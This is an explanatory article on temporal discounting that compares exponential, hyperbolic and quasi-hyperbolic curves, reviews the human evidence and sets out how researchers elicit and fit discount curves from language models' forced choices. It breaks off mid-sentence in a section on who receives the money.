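# Temporal discounting in language models: hyperbolic and exponential curves, and how they compare with human choices

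## What is temporal discounting, and how do exponential and hyperbolic curves differ?

Temporal discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes. For example, someone who chooses $100 now over $120 in a month values the later $120 less than the immediate $100. Economists call this an intertemporal choice, a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, usually a smaller one sooner and a larger one later. Psychologists and economists have given people such choices for decades. Researchers now give them to language models too, and describe the answers with the same curves they use for people.

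Each curve is a discount function, D(t), which gives the fraction of its immediate value that a reward keeps when it arrives after a delay t. D(0) is 1 because an immediate reward keeps its full value. If $120 in a month is worth $96 to somebody today, then D(1 month) is 96/120, or 0.8. The discount rate sets how steep the curve is, and it needs a unit of time, since 25% a month is far steeper than 25% a century. A patient person has a shallow curve and will wait for a modest premium.

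Someone who takes the $100 wants more than 20% extra to wait a month, but this one choice doesn't show why. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time preference" only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will ever arrive. Cheung (2024) points out in *Time Preference* that if the last $20 adds less satisfaction than the first $20, an observer who ignores this will overestimate the chooser's impatience. The arithmetic below assumes that the payments are certain and that $120 is exactly 1.2 times as good as $100.

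### Three discount functions

The exponential function, D(t) = exp(−rt), assumes that value falls by the same proportion in every period, like compound interest in reverse. If a sweet tomorrow is worth half a sweet today, a sweet the day after tomorrow is worth a quarter. Economists often write the function for whole periods as 1/(1 + ρ)^t, which describes the same curve with the rate expressed differently. For example, a ρ of 25% a month is equivalent to an r of 0.223 a month, because exp(0.223) is 1.25.

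The hyperbolic function is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). Value falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly. This corresponds to simple interest. If k is 0.25 per month, the chooser wants an extra $25 for each month that a $100 payment is delayed, with no interest on the interest.

The quasi-hyperbolic function, or β-δ model, sets D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^t for every later period, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Every delayed reward is multiplied once by β and then discounted exponentially, with δ as the fraction kept per period. A β below 1 represents present bias, an extra weight on immediate rewards. When β is 1, the model is exponential. In 1997, Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* took the function from a model of how one generation cares about the next and applied it to how one person cares about her later selves. The curve is not a hyperbola, but economists usually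 mean this model when they say "hyperbolic discounting", as Rasmusen (2008) complains in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*.

The exponential and hyperbolic curves differ in their rate of decline, −D′(t)/D(t), which is the proportion of its remaining value that a reward loses per unit of further delay. For the exponential, D′(t) is −r·exp(−rt), so the rate is r at every delay. For the hyperbola, D′(t) is −k/(1 + kt)², so the rate is k/(1 + kt), which shrinks as t grows. If k is 0.25 per month, the reward loses value at 25% a month at first, 6.25% a month after a year, and 2.5% a month after three years.

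Two curves that agree about the first month can therefore part company badly:

| Delay | Exponential, 25% a month | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 month | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 months | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 0.069 | 0.25 |
| 24 months | 0.0047 | 0.14 |
| 60 months | 0.0000015 | 0.0625 |

A million dollars five years away is worth $62,500 today to the hyperbolic chooser and about $1.50 to the exponential one.

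The shape of a discount curve (which family fits) and its steepness (how much value is gone by a given delay) are separate findings, so this table does not show that hyperbolic choosers in general care more about the future. The table's curves are set to agree at one month, and a different pair of rates reverses the result: over a year, an exponential chooser at 1% a month keeps 89% of a reward's value, while a hyperbolic chooser with k at 2 a month keeps 4%. The hyperbolic chooser keeps more only after about 61 years. Rasmusen gives the example of a quasi-hyperbolic curve that discounts more than an exponential one at year 3, about as much at year 6, and less at year 30, and he calls the question of which kind is more patient ill-formed. The reported result that hyperbolic curves fit larger language models better is therefore about shape, and does not establish how steeply those models discount.

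### The same two rewards, a year further off

A falling discount rate has a consequence that a constant rate cannot produce. In the original choice, the hyperbolic chooser with k at 0.25 a month values the $100 available now at $100 and the $120 available in a month at 120/1.25, or $96, so she takes the $100.

If we push both options back by twelve months, she chooses between $100 in twelve months and $120 in thirteen. The $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.25 × 12), or 25, and the $120 is worth 120/(1 + 0.25 × 13), or 28.2, so she takes the $120. Her choice has flipped, although the amounts and the one-month gap are the same. This is called a preference reversal, where someone prefers the later reward when both are far off but switches to the sooner one when it is close.

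An exponential chooser who discounts at 25% a month also takes $100 now over $120 in a month, because the $120 is worth only $96 today. With both options twelve months further away, the $100 is worth $6.87 and the $120 is worth $6.60. The chooser still prefers the $100, and would however long the added delay, because the ratio between the two values is always 100 to 96.

The choice between two rewards a gap d apart depends on D(t + d)/D(t), the fraction of value left after the extra wait. For the exponential, this fraction is exp(−rd), which depends only on the gap. For the hyperbola, it is (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + d)), which rises towards 1 as t grows, so an extra month's wait removes a smaller share of the value the further away it is. In the example, the fraction is 0.80 when the $100 is immediate and 0.94 when it is a year away. When the $100 is exactly one month away, the fraction is 100/120,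 or about 0.833, and both rewards have a present value of $80. If both are moved further into the future, the chooser prefers the $120.

A hyperbolic chooser does not reverse her preference on every pair of offers. If her k is 0.1 a month, $120 in a month is worth about $109 to her today, so she prefers it to $100 now, and she still prefers the $120 when both payments are pushed back equally. With these amounts, only a k above 0.2 a month produces a reversal. A chooser who doesn't reverse on one pair may therefore still have a hyperbolic curve, and an experimenter who wants to see a reversal has to pick amounts that suit the chooser's discount rate.

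The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches preference more abruptly. With β at 0.8 and δ at 0.96 a month, $120 in a month is worth about $92 today, so the chooser takes the immediate $100. If both rewards are delayed by a month or more, β reduces both equally, and the chooser prefers the $120. Cheung concludes from these patterns that differences in exponential discounting predict how far-sighted people's choices are in general, but not that someone will succumb to temptation. To predict that, a model has to let preferences change as a reward comes near.

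### Time consistency, and why the exponential became the standard

The hyperbolic chooser was asked both questions on the same day. Suppose she always discounts from the current day. Today she plans to take $120 in thirteen months rather than $100 in twelve. Twelve months later, the $100 is available immediately and the $120 is a month away, so she again values the $120 at only $96. She abandons her plan, though she has learned nothing new and her circumstances are the same. Preferences are time-consistent if they do not change in this way merely because time has passed.

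Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may rethink the plan at any later date. He showed that the original plan remains the best one at every later date only if the discount function falls at a constant proportional rate, which makes it exponential. With such a function, he explained, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person has no reason to change the plan.

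The result depends on whether the discount is tied to how far away a pleasure is or to its calendar date, a distinction Strotz made. Somebody may give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because it is her birthday, and that weight does not change as the day approaches. Only weights that depend on distance change as time passes. Rasmusen extends the point with a father who discounts his daughter's consumption at 10% a year for seven years, up to a fixed date, and at 5% after it, because he expects her to grow less impatient. His discount rate varies, but his plans stay consistent. They would become inconsistent only if he restarted the seven years of 10% each time he reconsidered them.

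The exponential model predates this argument. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937 as a simplification, called its central assumption "completely arbitrary", and disclaimed any bearing on welfare. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans added to its standing by showing that it follows from a set of plausible-looking axioms, but he did not defend it as realistic either. According to Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the claim that a rational person *ought* to discount exponentially draws its force from Strotz's theorem, since other people can exploit someone whose preferences reverse over time.

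Suppose the hyperbolic chooser from the example holds a promise of $100 in twelve months. A trader offers to swap it for $120 in thirteen months, for a fee of $3 now. She accepts because the swap raises the present value of her promise from $25 to $28.20, which is more than the fee. A year later, the trader offers her $100 immediately for the $120 due in a month, again for $3. She accepts because she now values the $120 at $96, and the trade leaves her with $97 after the fee. She now has the $100 she was first promised, but has paid $6 in fees. The trader cannot do this to an exponential chooser, whatever her discount rate.

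This argument does not apply to the discount rate itself. Economists traditionally don't criticize a high rate, only preferences that conflict with each other. Callender observes that an exponential discounter may care about almost nothing but the present, and be ruined by choices that are perfectly consistent. By the same standard, a low rate shows that someone is willing to wait, not that they are rational.

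Some philosophers, known as time neutralists, hold that all time discounting is irrational and that the right rate is zero. Greene makes their case in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. The Victorian economist W. S. Jevons held a similar view, that time should have no influence once uncertainty is accounted for. Derek Parfit made an opposing argument, which Frederick and colleagues consider the most compelling one for discounting. He argued that a person's ties to her future self, which include her present hopes, loves and ideals, weaken with time, and that it cannot be irrational to care less about that future self when the ties that matter are weaker.

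Callender denies that exponential discounting is a requirement at all. He objects that the story above leaves out a premise. A person who prefers $100 now to $120 later, but prefers the $120 when both payments are pushed back a year, has not changed her mind. She holds two preferences about two different pairs at the same moment. To conclude that she will change her mind, we must also assume that her preferences don't depend on the date. Suppose she wants $100 today because her rent is due, and expects no such trouble next year. When next year comes, the rent is paid and she waits for the $120 as she said she would. Her answers on the first day looked hyperbolic, but no trader can make money from her. Callender thinks the best case for the exponential standard is to defend the missing premise by arguing that a mere date is an arbitrary thing to care about, but he still finds this unconvincing.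 He seems right, at least for choosers whose circumstances change, which is most of them. It is best to treat the exponential curve as a benchmark with one known virtue, and a departure from it as a description of the chooser rather than a criticism.

### What a "preference" is when a language model chooses

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, they train it further on example conversations, on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and often on tasks with checkable solutions, until it works as an assistant that answers questions. If someone asks the assistant whether it would take $100 now or $120 in a month, it will usually name one.

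A model's preference is a regularity in its choices. If it names the $120 in ninety trials out of a hundred, it prefers the $120 in the only sense that the curves require. This doesn't imply that the model wants money, finds waiting unpleasant or experiences anything. Economists already used the word in a similarly narrow sense for people. In the theory that Samuelson built on, as Callender describes it, one outcome is more valuable to a person than another if she prefers it, whether or not it brings her more pleasure.

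People's choices, though, normally reflect real consequences, because people spend the money and wait out the month, while the model does neither. A k of 0.25 a month fitted to the model's answers summarises those answers, and only experiments can show whether the same number would describe its behaviour in any other task. "Now" and "in a month" are also just words in a prompt. A researcher can ask about both pairs of rewards and find a reversal between the two answers, but both choices are made on the first day of the story above. To test whether the model would abandon a plan, the researcher has to write a new prompt set on the later day, which includes the earlier choice and offers the $100.

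## How do people discount, and how firm is the hyperbolic finding?

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how large a later prize would have to be for them to find it as attractive as $15 immediately. *Exponential discounting anomalies* reports median answers of $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for one year and $100 for three years. The implied annual exponential discount rate, ln(later sum/15) divided by the delay in years, falls from 277% for three months to 139% for one year and 63% for three years. Someone who discounted exponentially and asked for $30 after three months would ask for $240 after one year and more than $61,000 after three years.

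A hyperbola comes much closer, though no single k fits all three answers. The $30 answer implies a k of 4 a year, the $60 answer 3, and the $100 answer 1.9. Thaler's design may explain some of this decline. He kept the immediate prize at $15, so the later prize grew with the delay, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

Most of the fall in the discount rate may also happen early. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes a comparison across studies in which the discount factor has no relationship to the length of the delay once studies with horizons of a year or less are excluded. This is weak evidence because the studies used different questions and different participants, but the pattern looks more like an early drop followed by a steady rate than like a hyperbola, whose rate keeps falling.

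### From pigeons to the Monetary Choice Questionnaire

*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* recounts how the tasks psychologists give people evolved from experiments on rats and pigeons. The usual discounting equation also came from those experiments. In 1987 James Mazur let pigeons peck a red key for 2 seconds of access to grain after a fixed delay, or a green key for 6 seconds after a delay he adjusted until the birds chose both keys equally often. He could then lengthen the fixed delay and see how much longer the pigeons would wait for the bigger meal.

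The two curves predict different trade-offs between delays, as *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* describes for a simulated learner. For an exponential chooser, only the time between the rewards matters, so adding a second to the small reward's delay balances adding a second to the large reward's delay. For a hyperbolic chooser, the added delays balance when their ratio equals the ratio of the rewards' values. If 6 seconds of grain is worth three times as much as 2 seconds, each extra second of delay for the small reward on the red key balances three for the large reward on the green key. The hyperbolic equation accurately predicted the pigeons' indifference points.

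The hyperbola usually fitted people's choices well too. Bickel, Odum and Madden (1999), in *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking*, compared the two curves on the choices of current smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked, and the hyperbola fitted better in 74 of 89 comparisons. Madden, Bickel and Jacobs (1999), in *Discounting of delayed rewards in opioid-dependent outpatients*, also found smaller errors with the hyperbola. Each curve has one adjustable parameter, so the hyperbola's better fit was not due to extra parameters.

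Many later researchers assumed the hyperbola and measured only k. Their most common short instrument is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which has 27 fixed questions, nine for each of three sizes of delayed reward. Each question has a k at which a hyperbolic chooser would be indifferent between the two rewards, equal to (later sum/immediate sum − 1) divided by the delay. That k is 0.006 a day for $55 now or $75 in 61 days, and 0.016 a day for $54 now or $80 in 30 days. Someone who takes the $55 but waits for the $80 has a k between the two, and the scorer assigns her their geometric mean, about 0.01.

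The best-known human values of k come from Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*. They gave such choices to 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 controls of similar age, with immediate rewards of $11 to $80, delayed rewards of $25 to $85, and delays from a week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving their choice on one randomly drawn question. The average k was about 0.025 a day for the heroin group and 0.013 a day for the controls.

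With a k of 0.013 a day, a reward loses half its value in 77 days. It keeps 72% after 30 days and about 17% after a year, because 1/(1 + 0.013 × 365) is 0.174. With the patients' k, it keeps 57% after 30 days and 10% after a year. The one-year figures go beyond the delays that Kirby and colleagues asked about, so they depend on the hyperbola holding at longer delays. An exponential curve that matches the controls' hyperbola at six months leaves 9% after a year. The questionnaire can't show which figure is correct, because its scoring formula assumes a hyperbola and estimates only how steep it is.

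### Larger sums, different countries and present bias

People usually discount a large sum less steeply than a small one, which psychologists call the magnitude effect. For example, someone may take $500 now over $550 in a year, but wait for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 now. Neither the exponential nor the hyperbolic function can produce this pattern with a single rate, because D(t) removes the same fraction from any amount. (The effect could come from how people value money rather than from how they treat time.)

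*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of this and related patterns. The researchers collected 25,877 responses and discarded nearly half for failed attention checks, haste or incomplete surveys, which left 13,629 people in 61 countries. All the choices were hypothetical. Respondents first chose between roughly a tenth of their country's average monthly household income now and 10% more in a year ($500 or $550 in the United States). Those who took the money now saw the later offer rise to $600 and then $750, while those who waited saw it fall to $510 and then $505. The researchers repeated the series with payments instead of gains, and with a full month's income.

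They then summarised each person's answers in a score from 0, for always waiting for gains and paying early, to 19, for always taking gains early and delaying payments. The average was 10.3, and national averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation in scores, so two people from the same country often differ more than the averages of two countries do. Scores were higher in poorer and more unequal countries, and much higher where inflation was extreme.

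People can score high because of inflation, even if they aren't impatient. Where prices rise 50% a year, 750 in a year buys only what 500 buys today, so people gain nothing by waiting, even with the study's most generous offer. Ruggeri and colleagues reject the idea that people on low incomes are unstable decision-makers, and argue that a bad financial environment leads almost anyone to prefer money now.

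Present bias is the pattern most closely tied to the shape of the discount curve. Ainslie (1991) reports that a majority of adults would rather have $50 immediately than $100 in two years, but almost no one prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. A hyperbolic curve predicts this reversal for anyone whose k is above 0.5 a year. She takes the immediate $50 over $100 in two years, but she would choose $100 in six years over $50 in four whatever her k.

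The reversal is less common in the 61-country data. Ruggeri and colleagues counted people as present-biased if they took the smaller sum now but waited for the larger one when both were delayed by another year. Present bias was more common than magnitude effects, which appeared in 13.8% of people, but less common than a tendency to discount gains more than losses, which appeared in 40.1%. Only 54% showed any of the anomalies. A low count does not rule out hyperbolic curves, because the survey used the same few percentages for everyone, whatever their k. Measuring each person's curve first and tailoring the offers to it would address this.

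### Predicting when a person will reverse

Glautier and colleagues (2022), in *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, did this in a preregistered study, fixing their predictions and analysis before collecting data. Participants first answered 160 questions, each offering a choice between an immediate sum and either £820 or £1,000 after a delay of a week to two years. A program fitted hyperbolic and exponential curves to each person's answers, with separate discount rates for the two amounts. It then immediately computed new pairs of offers on which that person was predicted to reverse their preference, along with pairs on which they were predicted always to wait or always to take the smaller sum.

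The exponential curves could also predict reversals, because the smaller reward had its own discount rate. Suppose someone discounts $100 at 5% a month and $120 at 3%. She takes $100 now over $120 in a year, because the $120 is worth about $84 to her. If both rewards are two years further away, the $100 is worth $30 and the $120 is worth $41, so she waits for the $120. A reversal is therefore proof of a hyperbola only if the chooser discounts both amounts at the same rate.

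The predictions for the steady pairs mostly came true, but very few of the 107 participants in the final analysis reversed where either curve predicted. Most took the smaller reward both times, showing more impatience than their fitted curves implied, possibly because the new offers were delayed by 54 months on average, compared with about 4 in the first stage. Glautier and colleagues think shorter delays might have revealed reversals, but an earlier experiment they describe gives little reason to expect this. In that experiment, by Kable and Glimcher, most people did not switch where a hyperbola predicted, and those who did were as likely to switch in the wrong direction as in the right one.

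Neither kind of curve was clearly better. When the researchers used the first-stage curves to predict second-stage choices, the exponential did better for only 32 of the 107 people. But when they fitted curves to all the choices together, the exponential with a single rate was by far the best overall, although the two families did about equally well when counted by person.

The fitting method may matter. Most older studies estimated indifference points and drew the curve that passed closest to them. Glautier and colleagues looked for the curve that made each person's actual choices most probable, and they note that other studies using this method show no clear advantage for the hyperbola either. Their sample was also unusual, because they dropped 89 people whose answers did not decline in an orderly way with delay, and then 84 more who did not discount the smaller amount more steeply. The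 result shows that a curve can describe a set of answers well and still fail to predict the next ones, but it doesn't overturn the older fits.

### A hyperbolic pattern without any delay

The experiments above don't explain why discount rates fall as delays get longer. The traditional explanation is a motive, such as the pull of immediate rewards. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tests a different explanation, that people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth and respond too little to the length of the delay. Someone who marks down every delayed sum by a similar amount will look very impatient over one month and fairly patient over seven years, regardless of how patient she actually is.

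Their main test compared choices that involved a delay with similar choices that did not. In one task, 500 people chose between sums of money paid at different dates. In the other, which the researchers call an atemporal mirror, the same people valued sums that would be paid immediately but "shrunk" by 4% a given number of times. For example, $50 shrunk 12 times is worth 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.60, and any other valuation is a mistake that loses money. The delay choices were hypothetical, while the mirror choices could earn participants a real bonus.

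People nonetheless undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. In the choices with delays, the implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirror choices, which involved no waiting, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra 12 shrinking steps, or 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β-δ model to the mirror choices, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also a β of 0.85, which an economist who saw only the estimate would interpret as present bias.

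Another 645 people made ordinary delay choices, said how certain they were of each valuation, and answered some questions twice. They gave a different answer to 60% of the repeated questions. Between delays of about one month and 84 months, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people were unsure of their valuation, but only by a factor of 2 when they were fully certain. Among answers that were both certain and consistent, the decline was a tenth as strong as among the rest. Choices became more hyperbolic when the researchers made some questions harder by writing an amount of money or a date as an arithmetic problem and setting a 25-second limit.

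Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the decline in discount rates. That figure seems too precise, because people who are certain and consistent may differ from others in more than their error rate. The mirror tasks show that errors can produce the pattern, but not that they produce nearly all of it when there is a real delay. People's answers in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34, which is high for this field but accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The broader conclusion is much safer, because the arithmetic manipulation also supports it and doesn't share the weaknesses of the comparison between careful and careless answers.

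Some present bias remained. When the researchers delayed both payments by four or six months without changing the gap between them, the implied annual rate fell by about 4 percentage points. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised it. The effect was no larger among uncertain people or in the harder questions. This design keeps the length of the wait constant, whereas in Thaler's question the wait gets longer each time the reward is moved further away. Insensitivity to the length of the wait can therefore distort a curve built from his kind of question, but it has much less influence on a comparison of equal gaps. The remaining bias was much smaller than estimates based on the shape of the curve suggest.

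### What choices about money measure

An older objection is that choices between sooner and later payments may not reveal how impatient people are, because people can save and borrow. Suppose someone badly wants $100 today and can borrow at 1% a month. She should still choose $120 in a month over $100 today, because she can borrow $100 now, repay $101 out of the $120, and keep $19. If she calculates like this, her choice depends on the interest rate she faces, and her impatience affects only what she does with the money.

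Because meals are harder to borrow against than cash, Enke and colleagues ran another version with 500 people and food-delivery vouchers worth $40 to $50, each valid for only seven days. Some participants received the vouchers they chose. Uncertain and inconsistent answers were again more hyperbolic, so the pattern isn't limited to cash. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, they argue that money choices contain little information about time preference mainly because the options are hard to value, rather than because people can borrow. They acknowledge that these choices still predict saving, education and exercise. This may be because people use the same rough methods in life as in the experiment, or because the answers do contain some information about patience.

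It is safe to say that groups of people discount hyperbolically when they answer questions about money. They demand a higher premium per month for a short wait than for a long one. This does not establish that each person uses a hyperbolic function to value delayed rewards, that her fitted k will predict when she changes her mind, or that the bend in the curve measures temptation. Steepness also varies widely between studies. A reward a year away keeps 25% of its value in Thaler's median answer and about 17% with the k estimated for Kirby's controls, while the β-δ estimates from the 645 people in the study of certainty imply between 44% and 53%. Testing whether a language model is more patient than people therefore requires giving both the same questions, with the same sums and delays.

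## How is a discount curve obtained from a language model?

Researchers infer a language model's discount curve from its choices. For each delay, they find the later amount that the model picks as often as an immediate payment, and then fit a curve to the results. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method and reported hyperbolic curves in larger models. The steps below mostly follow that paper.

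### From a prompt to an indifference point

The researcher first chooses the amounts and delays. Mazeika and colleagues kept the immediate payment at $1,000 and offered between 0.5 and 30 times that sum after delays of 1 to 60 months. The multipliers below 1 serve as a check, since a model that chooses $500 later over $1,000 now is probably not responding to the amounts.

The prompt is a forced choice between two options. The template in *Utility Engineering* has descriptions of two states of the world, labelled A and B, followed by a question about which one the model would prefer and an instruction to reply with only the letter. Without that instruction, the model can answer that it depends, or that it has no preferences.

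Models sometimes favour one answer letter regardless of the option it labels, so the researcher asks each question in both orders and averages the answers. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and still answered A when they swapped the two. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They support this by showing that utility models fitted to order-averaged answers better predicted choices left out of the fit.

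This reading is plausible, but it can make an indifference point look more precise than it is. Suppose a model answers A for every later payment from $1,200 to $1,600, whichever option is labelled A. Averaged over the two orders, it chooses the later payment 50% of the time across the whole range. A fitted curve will put the indifference point near $1,400, although the model's answers are the same at every amount in that range.

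The researcher then repeats each question, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the sampling favours probable words. At a temperature of 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their prompts ten times at a temperature of 1. Ten answers give an imprecise estimate of how often the model chooses an option. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hundred answers.

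A researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can read the probabilities of A and B directly instead of sampling answers. This only works if the letter is the first thing the model writes. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of A depends on that reasoning, so the researcher has to sample complete answers.

For each delay, the researcher now has the share of answers that took the later payment at each amount. The next step is to fit a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

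P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(m − M)))

Here m is the later payment as a multiple of the immediate one, s sets how abruptly the choices change, and M, the indifference point, is the multiple at which P is one half. If $1,000 now is as good as $1,000 × M later, each later dollar is worth 1/M of an immediate dollar, so 1/M is the estimate of D at that delay. Repeating this for every delay gives the points of an empirical discount curve.

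Calculating D as 1/M assumes that twice the money is twice as good. Cheung warned that this overstates impatience if extra money matters progressively less. Suppose M is 1.3 and the model's choices imply that a sum x is worth x^0.8. The correct D is then 1.3^−0.8, or 0.81, but 1/M gives 0.77. The shape of the curve is less affected, because this kind of diminishing value makes an exponential curve look steeper but still exponential.

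### A worked curve fit

In this invented example, a model chooses between $1,000 now and a larger sum in 12 months, 20 times for each sum, with each option listed first in half the trials. It takes the later payment 2 times at $1,100, 5 times at $1,200, 10 times at $1,300, 15 times at $1,400 and 18 times at $1,500. The best-fitting logistic curve has M = 1.3 and s of about 11, so D at 12 months is 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

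Both families of curve can pass through this point exactly. The hyperbola needs 1 + 12k = 1.3, so k is 0.025 a month. The exponential needs exp(12r) = 1.3, so r is 0.0219 a month. The two curves then predict these indifference points at other delays:

| Delay | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 a month | Exponential, r = 0.0219 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,025 | $1,022 |
| 6 months | $1,150 | $1,140 |
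| 12 months | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| 24 months | $1,600 | $1,690 |
| 60 months | $2,500 | $3,713 |

Within the first year, the two curves' predictions never differ by more than about $10. The 12-month estimate, based on a hundred answers, has a standard error of about $23, so a researcher who stopped at a year could not tell the curves apart. At 60 months, M is 2.5 on the hyperbola and 3.71 on the exponential, a difference that even a rough measurement can detect.

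In practice, researchers fit each family to all the delays at once, so even the wrong curve can roughly match the data. Suppose the model's indifference points at 6, 12, 24 and 60 months are exactly the hyperbolic ones in the table. The hyperbola then has no error. The best exponential is the one with the smallest mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the curve and the measured values of D. It has an r of about 0.0196 a month and an error of 0.033. Most of that error comes from the 60-month point, where the exponential misses by 0.091. Without that point, the best exponential is off by only 0.014 on average, about as much as the sampling noise in the 12-month estimate of D.

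Mazeika and colleagues also compared the two families by mean absolute error. But measuring errors in D gives short delays more influence. If an estimate of M is 10% too high, D changes by 0.089 at one month in this example and by only 0.036 at 60 months. Since the long delays distinguish the families, a careful study would check that the same curve fits better when errors are measured in M.

### Other instruments

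In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fixed the later payment at $1,000 and varied the immediate one from $0 to $1,000. They used delays from one month to 50 years and collected a hundred answers to each question. If a model takes the immediate payment half the time when it is $770, D is 0.77. The later payment is the same at every delay, so the magnitude effect cannot make the discount rate seem to fall with time. It may have done so in Thaler's questions and could do so in those of Mazeika and colleagues.

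Ross and colleagues fitted only the hyperbola, so their results give a discount rate, k, for each model but don't show whether an exponential would fit better. A fitting program will return a k even when the curve matches the data poorly. The hyperbola explained 99% of the variation in the indifference points for GPT-4 and 57% for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The price list method needs fewer prompts because it puts a series of choices in one prompt, and the model reports where it would switch options. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, used a list of eight questions. Option B was always 20 cents in four weeks. Option A was paid in one week, and its amount fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. The model had to reply with only the number of the first question where it would choose B.

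One reply therefore gives a whole indifference point, but it hides any inconsistency between choices. If asked about each pair separately, a model might take 20 cents over 18 but refuse it over 15, and a single number cannot show this. The list also has only one gap, of three weeks, so it cannot distinguish a hyperbolic curve from an exponential one. And since even the sooner payment is a week away, the list cannot detect an extra preference for immediate money.

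The one-cent steps are also too coarse to separate many discount rates. A chooser prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week if her annual rate is below ln(20/19) × 52/3, or about 89%. Models with rates of 5% and 50% a year would therefore both switch at the second question and look equally patient. The list would need larger sums or much longer delays to separate them.

The advantage of fixed questionnaires, such as the 27-question Monetary Choice Questionnaire described earlier, is that researchers already have human answers to the same questions. But that questionnaire measures only the steepness of the curve, and its designers chose the amounts with people in mind. If a model chooses $75 in 61 days over $55 now, this shows only that a 36% increase is enough for it to choose a two-month wait. Published questions may also appear in a model's training text. Ross and colleagues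 changed the wording of the original experiments for this reason, but still could not rule out that their models had memorised them.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) summarises each model by a single interest rate. The researchers offered the model $100 now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and plotted how often it took the later payment at each amount. For a chooser with a fixed interest rate, the plot would be a step, because it would always take the later payment above some amount and never below it. The model's score is the rate whose step lies closest to its actual answers. This score is easy to interpret and needs no indifference points, but using one rate for all delays assumes an exponential curve. Finding the curve's shape requires computing the rate separately for each delay, as the paper also does, and checking whether it falls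 as the delay grows. The invented hyperbolic model above would score about 30% a year at one month, 26% at one year and 18% at five years.

The remaining approach skips the separate logistic curves and estimates the discount function from all the choices together, by maximum likelihood. The researcher writes down how probable each choice would be for given parameters, for example

P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(A × D(t) − 1000)))

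where A is the later payment in dollars and D(t) is 1/(1 + kt). A program searches for the k and s that make the recorded answers most probable, then does the same with D(t) = exp(−rt). The family that makes the answers more probable fits better. This is how Glautier and colleagues fitted their human data. The method gives each question its due weight, since a point that rests on few or erratic answers pulls the curve less, and it can easily take in a β for present bias. Its weakness is the assumption about noise. The formula above uses the same s at every delay, and if a model's choices are really more erratic at long delays, the estimate of k can absorb some of that difference.

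Mazeika and colleagues used a related model for their main survey, in which language models compared 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. This model gives each outcome a utility that varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model has no discount function, so someone who added "$1,300 in a year" to the list would get a utility for it but would still have to fit a curve to such utilities.

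A grid of separate choices over several long delays is the best of these methods for finding the shape of the discount curve, whether the researcher analyses the choices with logistic curves or by maximum likelihood. A price list or questionnaire is adequate for quickly ranking models by patience, as long as its amounts suit the models.

### Decisions that change the answer

#### Who receives the money

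Mazeika and colleagues ask which outcome the model itself would prefer. Ross and colleagues tell the model it has two monetary options and must choose one. Fish and colleagues have the model choose on behalf of a user. Mazyaki and colleagues assign it personas, including a man, a woman, an AI agent, a finance minister and someone living through a disaster.

Asking a model to choose for itself is different from asking it to choose for a user. A model has no expenses, so when it chooses for itself it may give the answer a person typically would. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to explain its switching point, it replied that it had no use for money and had based its answer on a model of common human decision-making, though an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what produced the answer. Choosing for a user is closer to giving financial advice, where a sensible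 answer depends on interest rates and the user's savings. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled gambles differently when it played a character than when it advised one, so there is little reason to expect a single discount curve to cover both roles.

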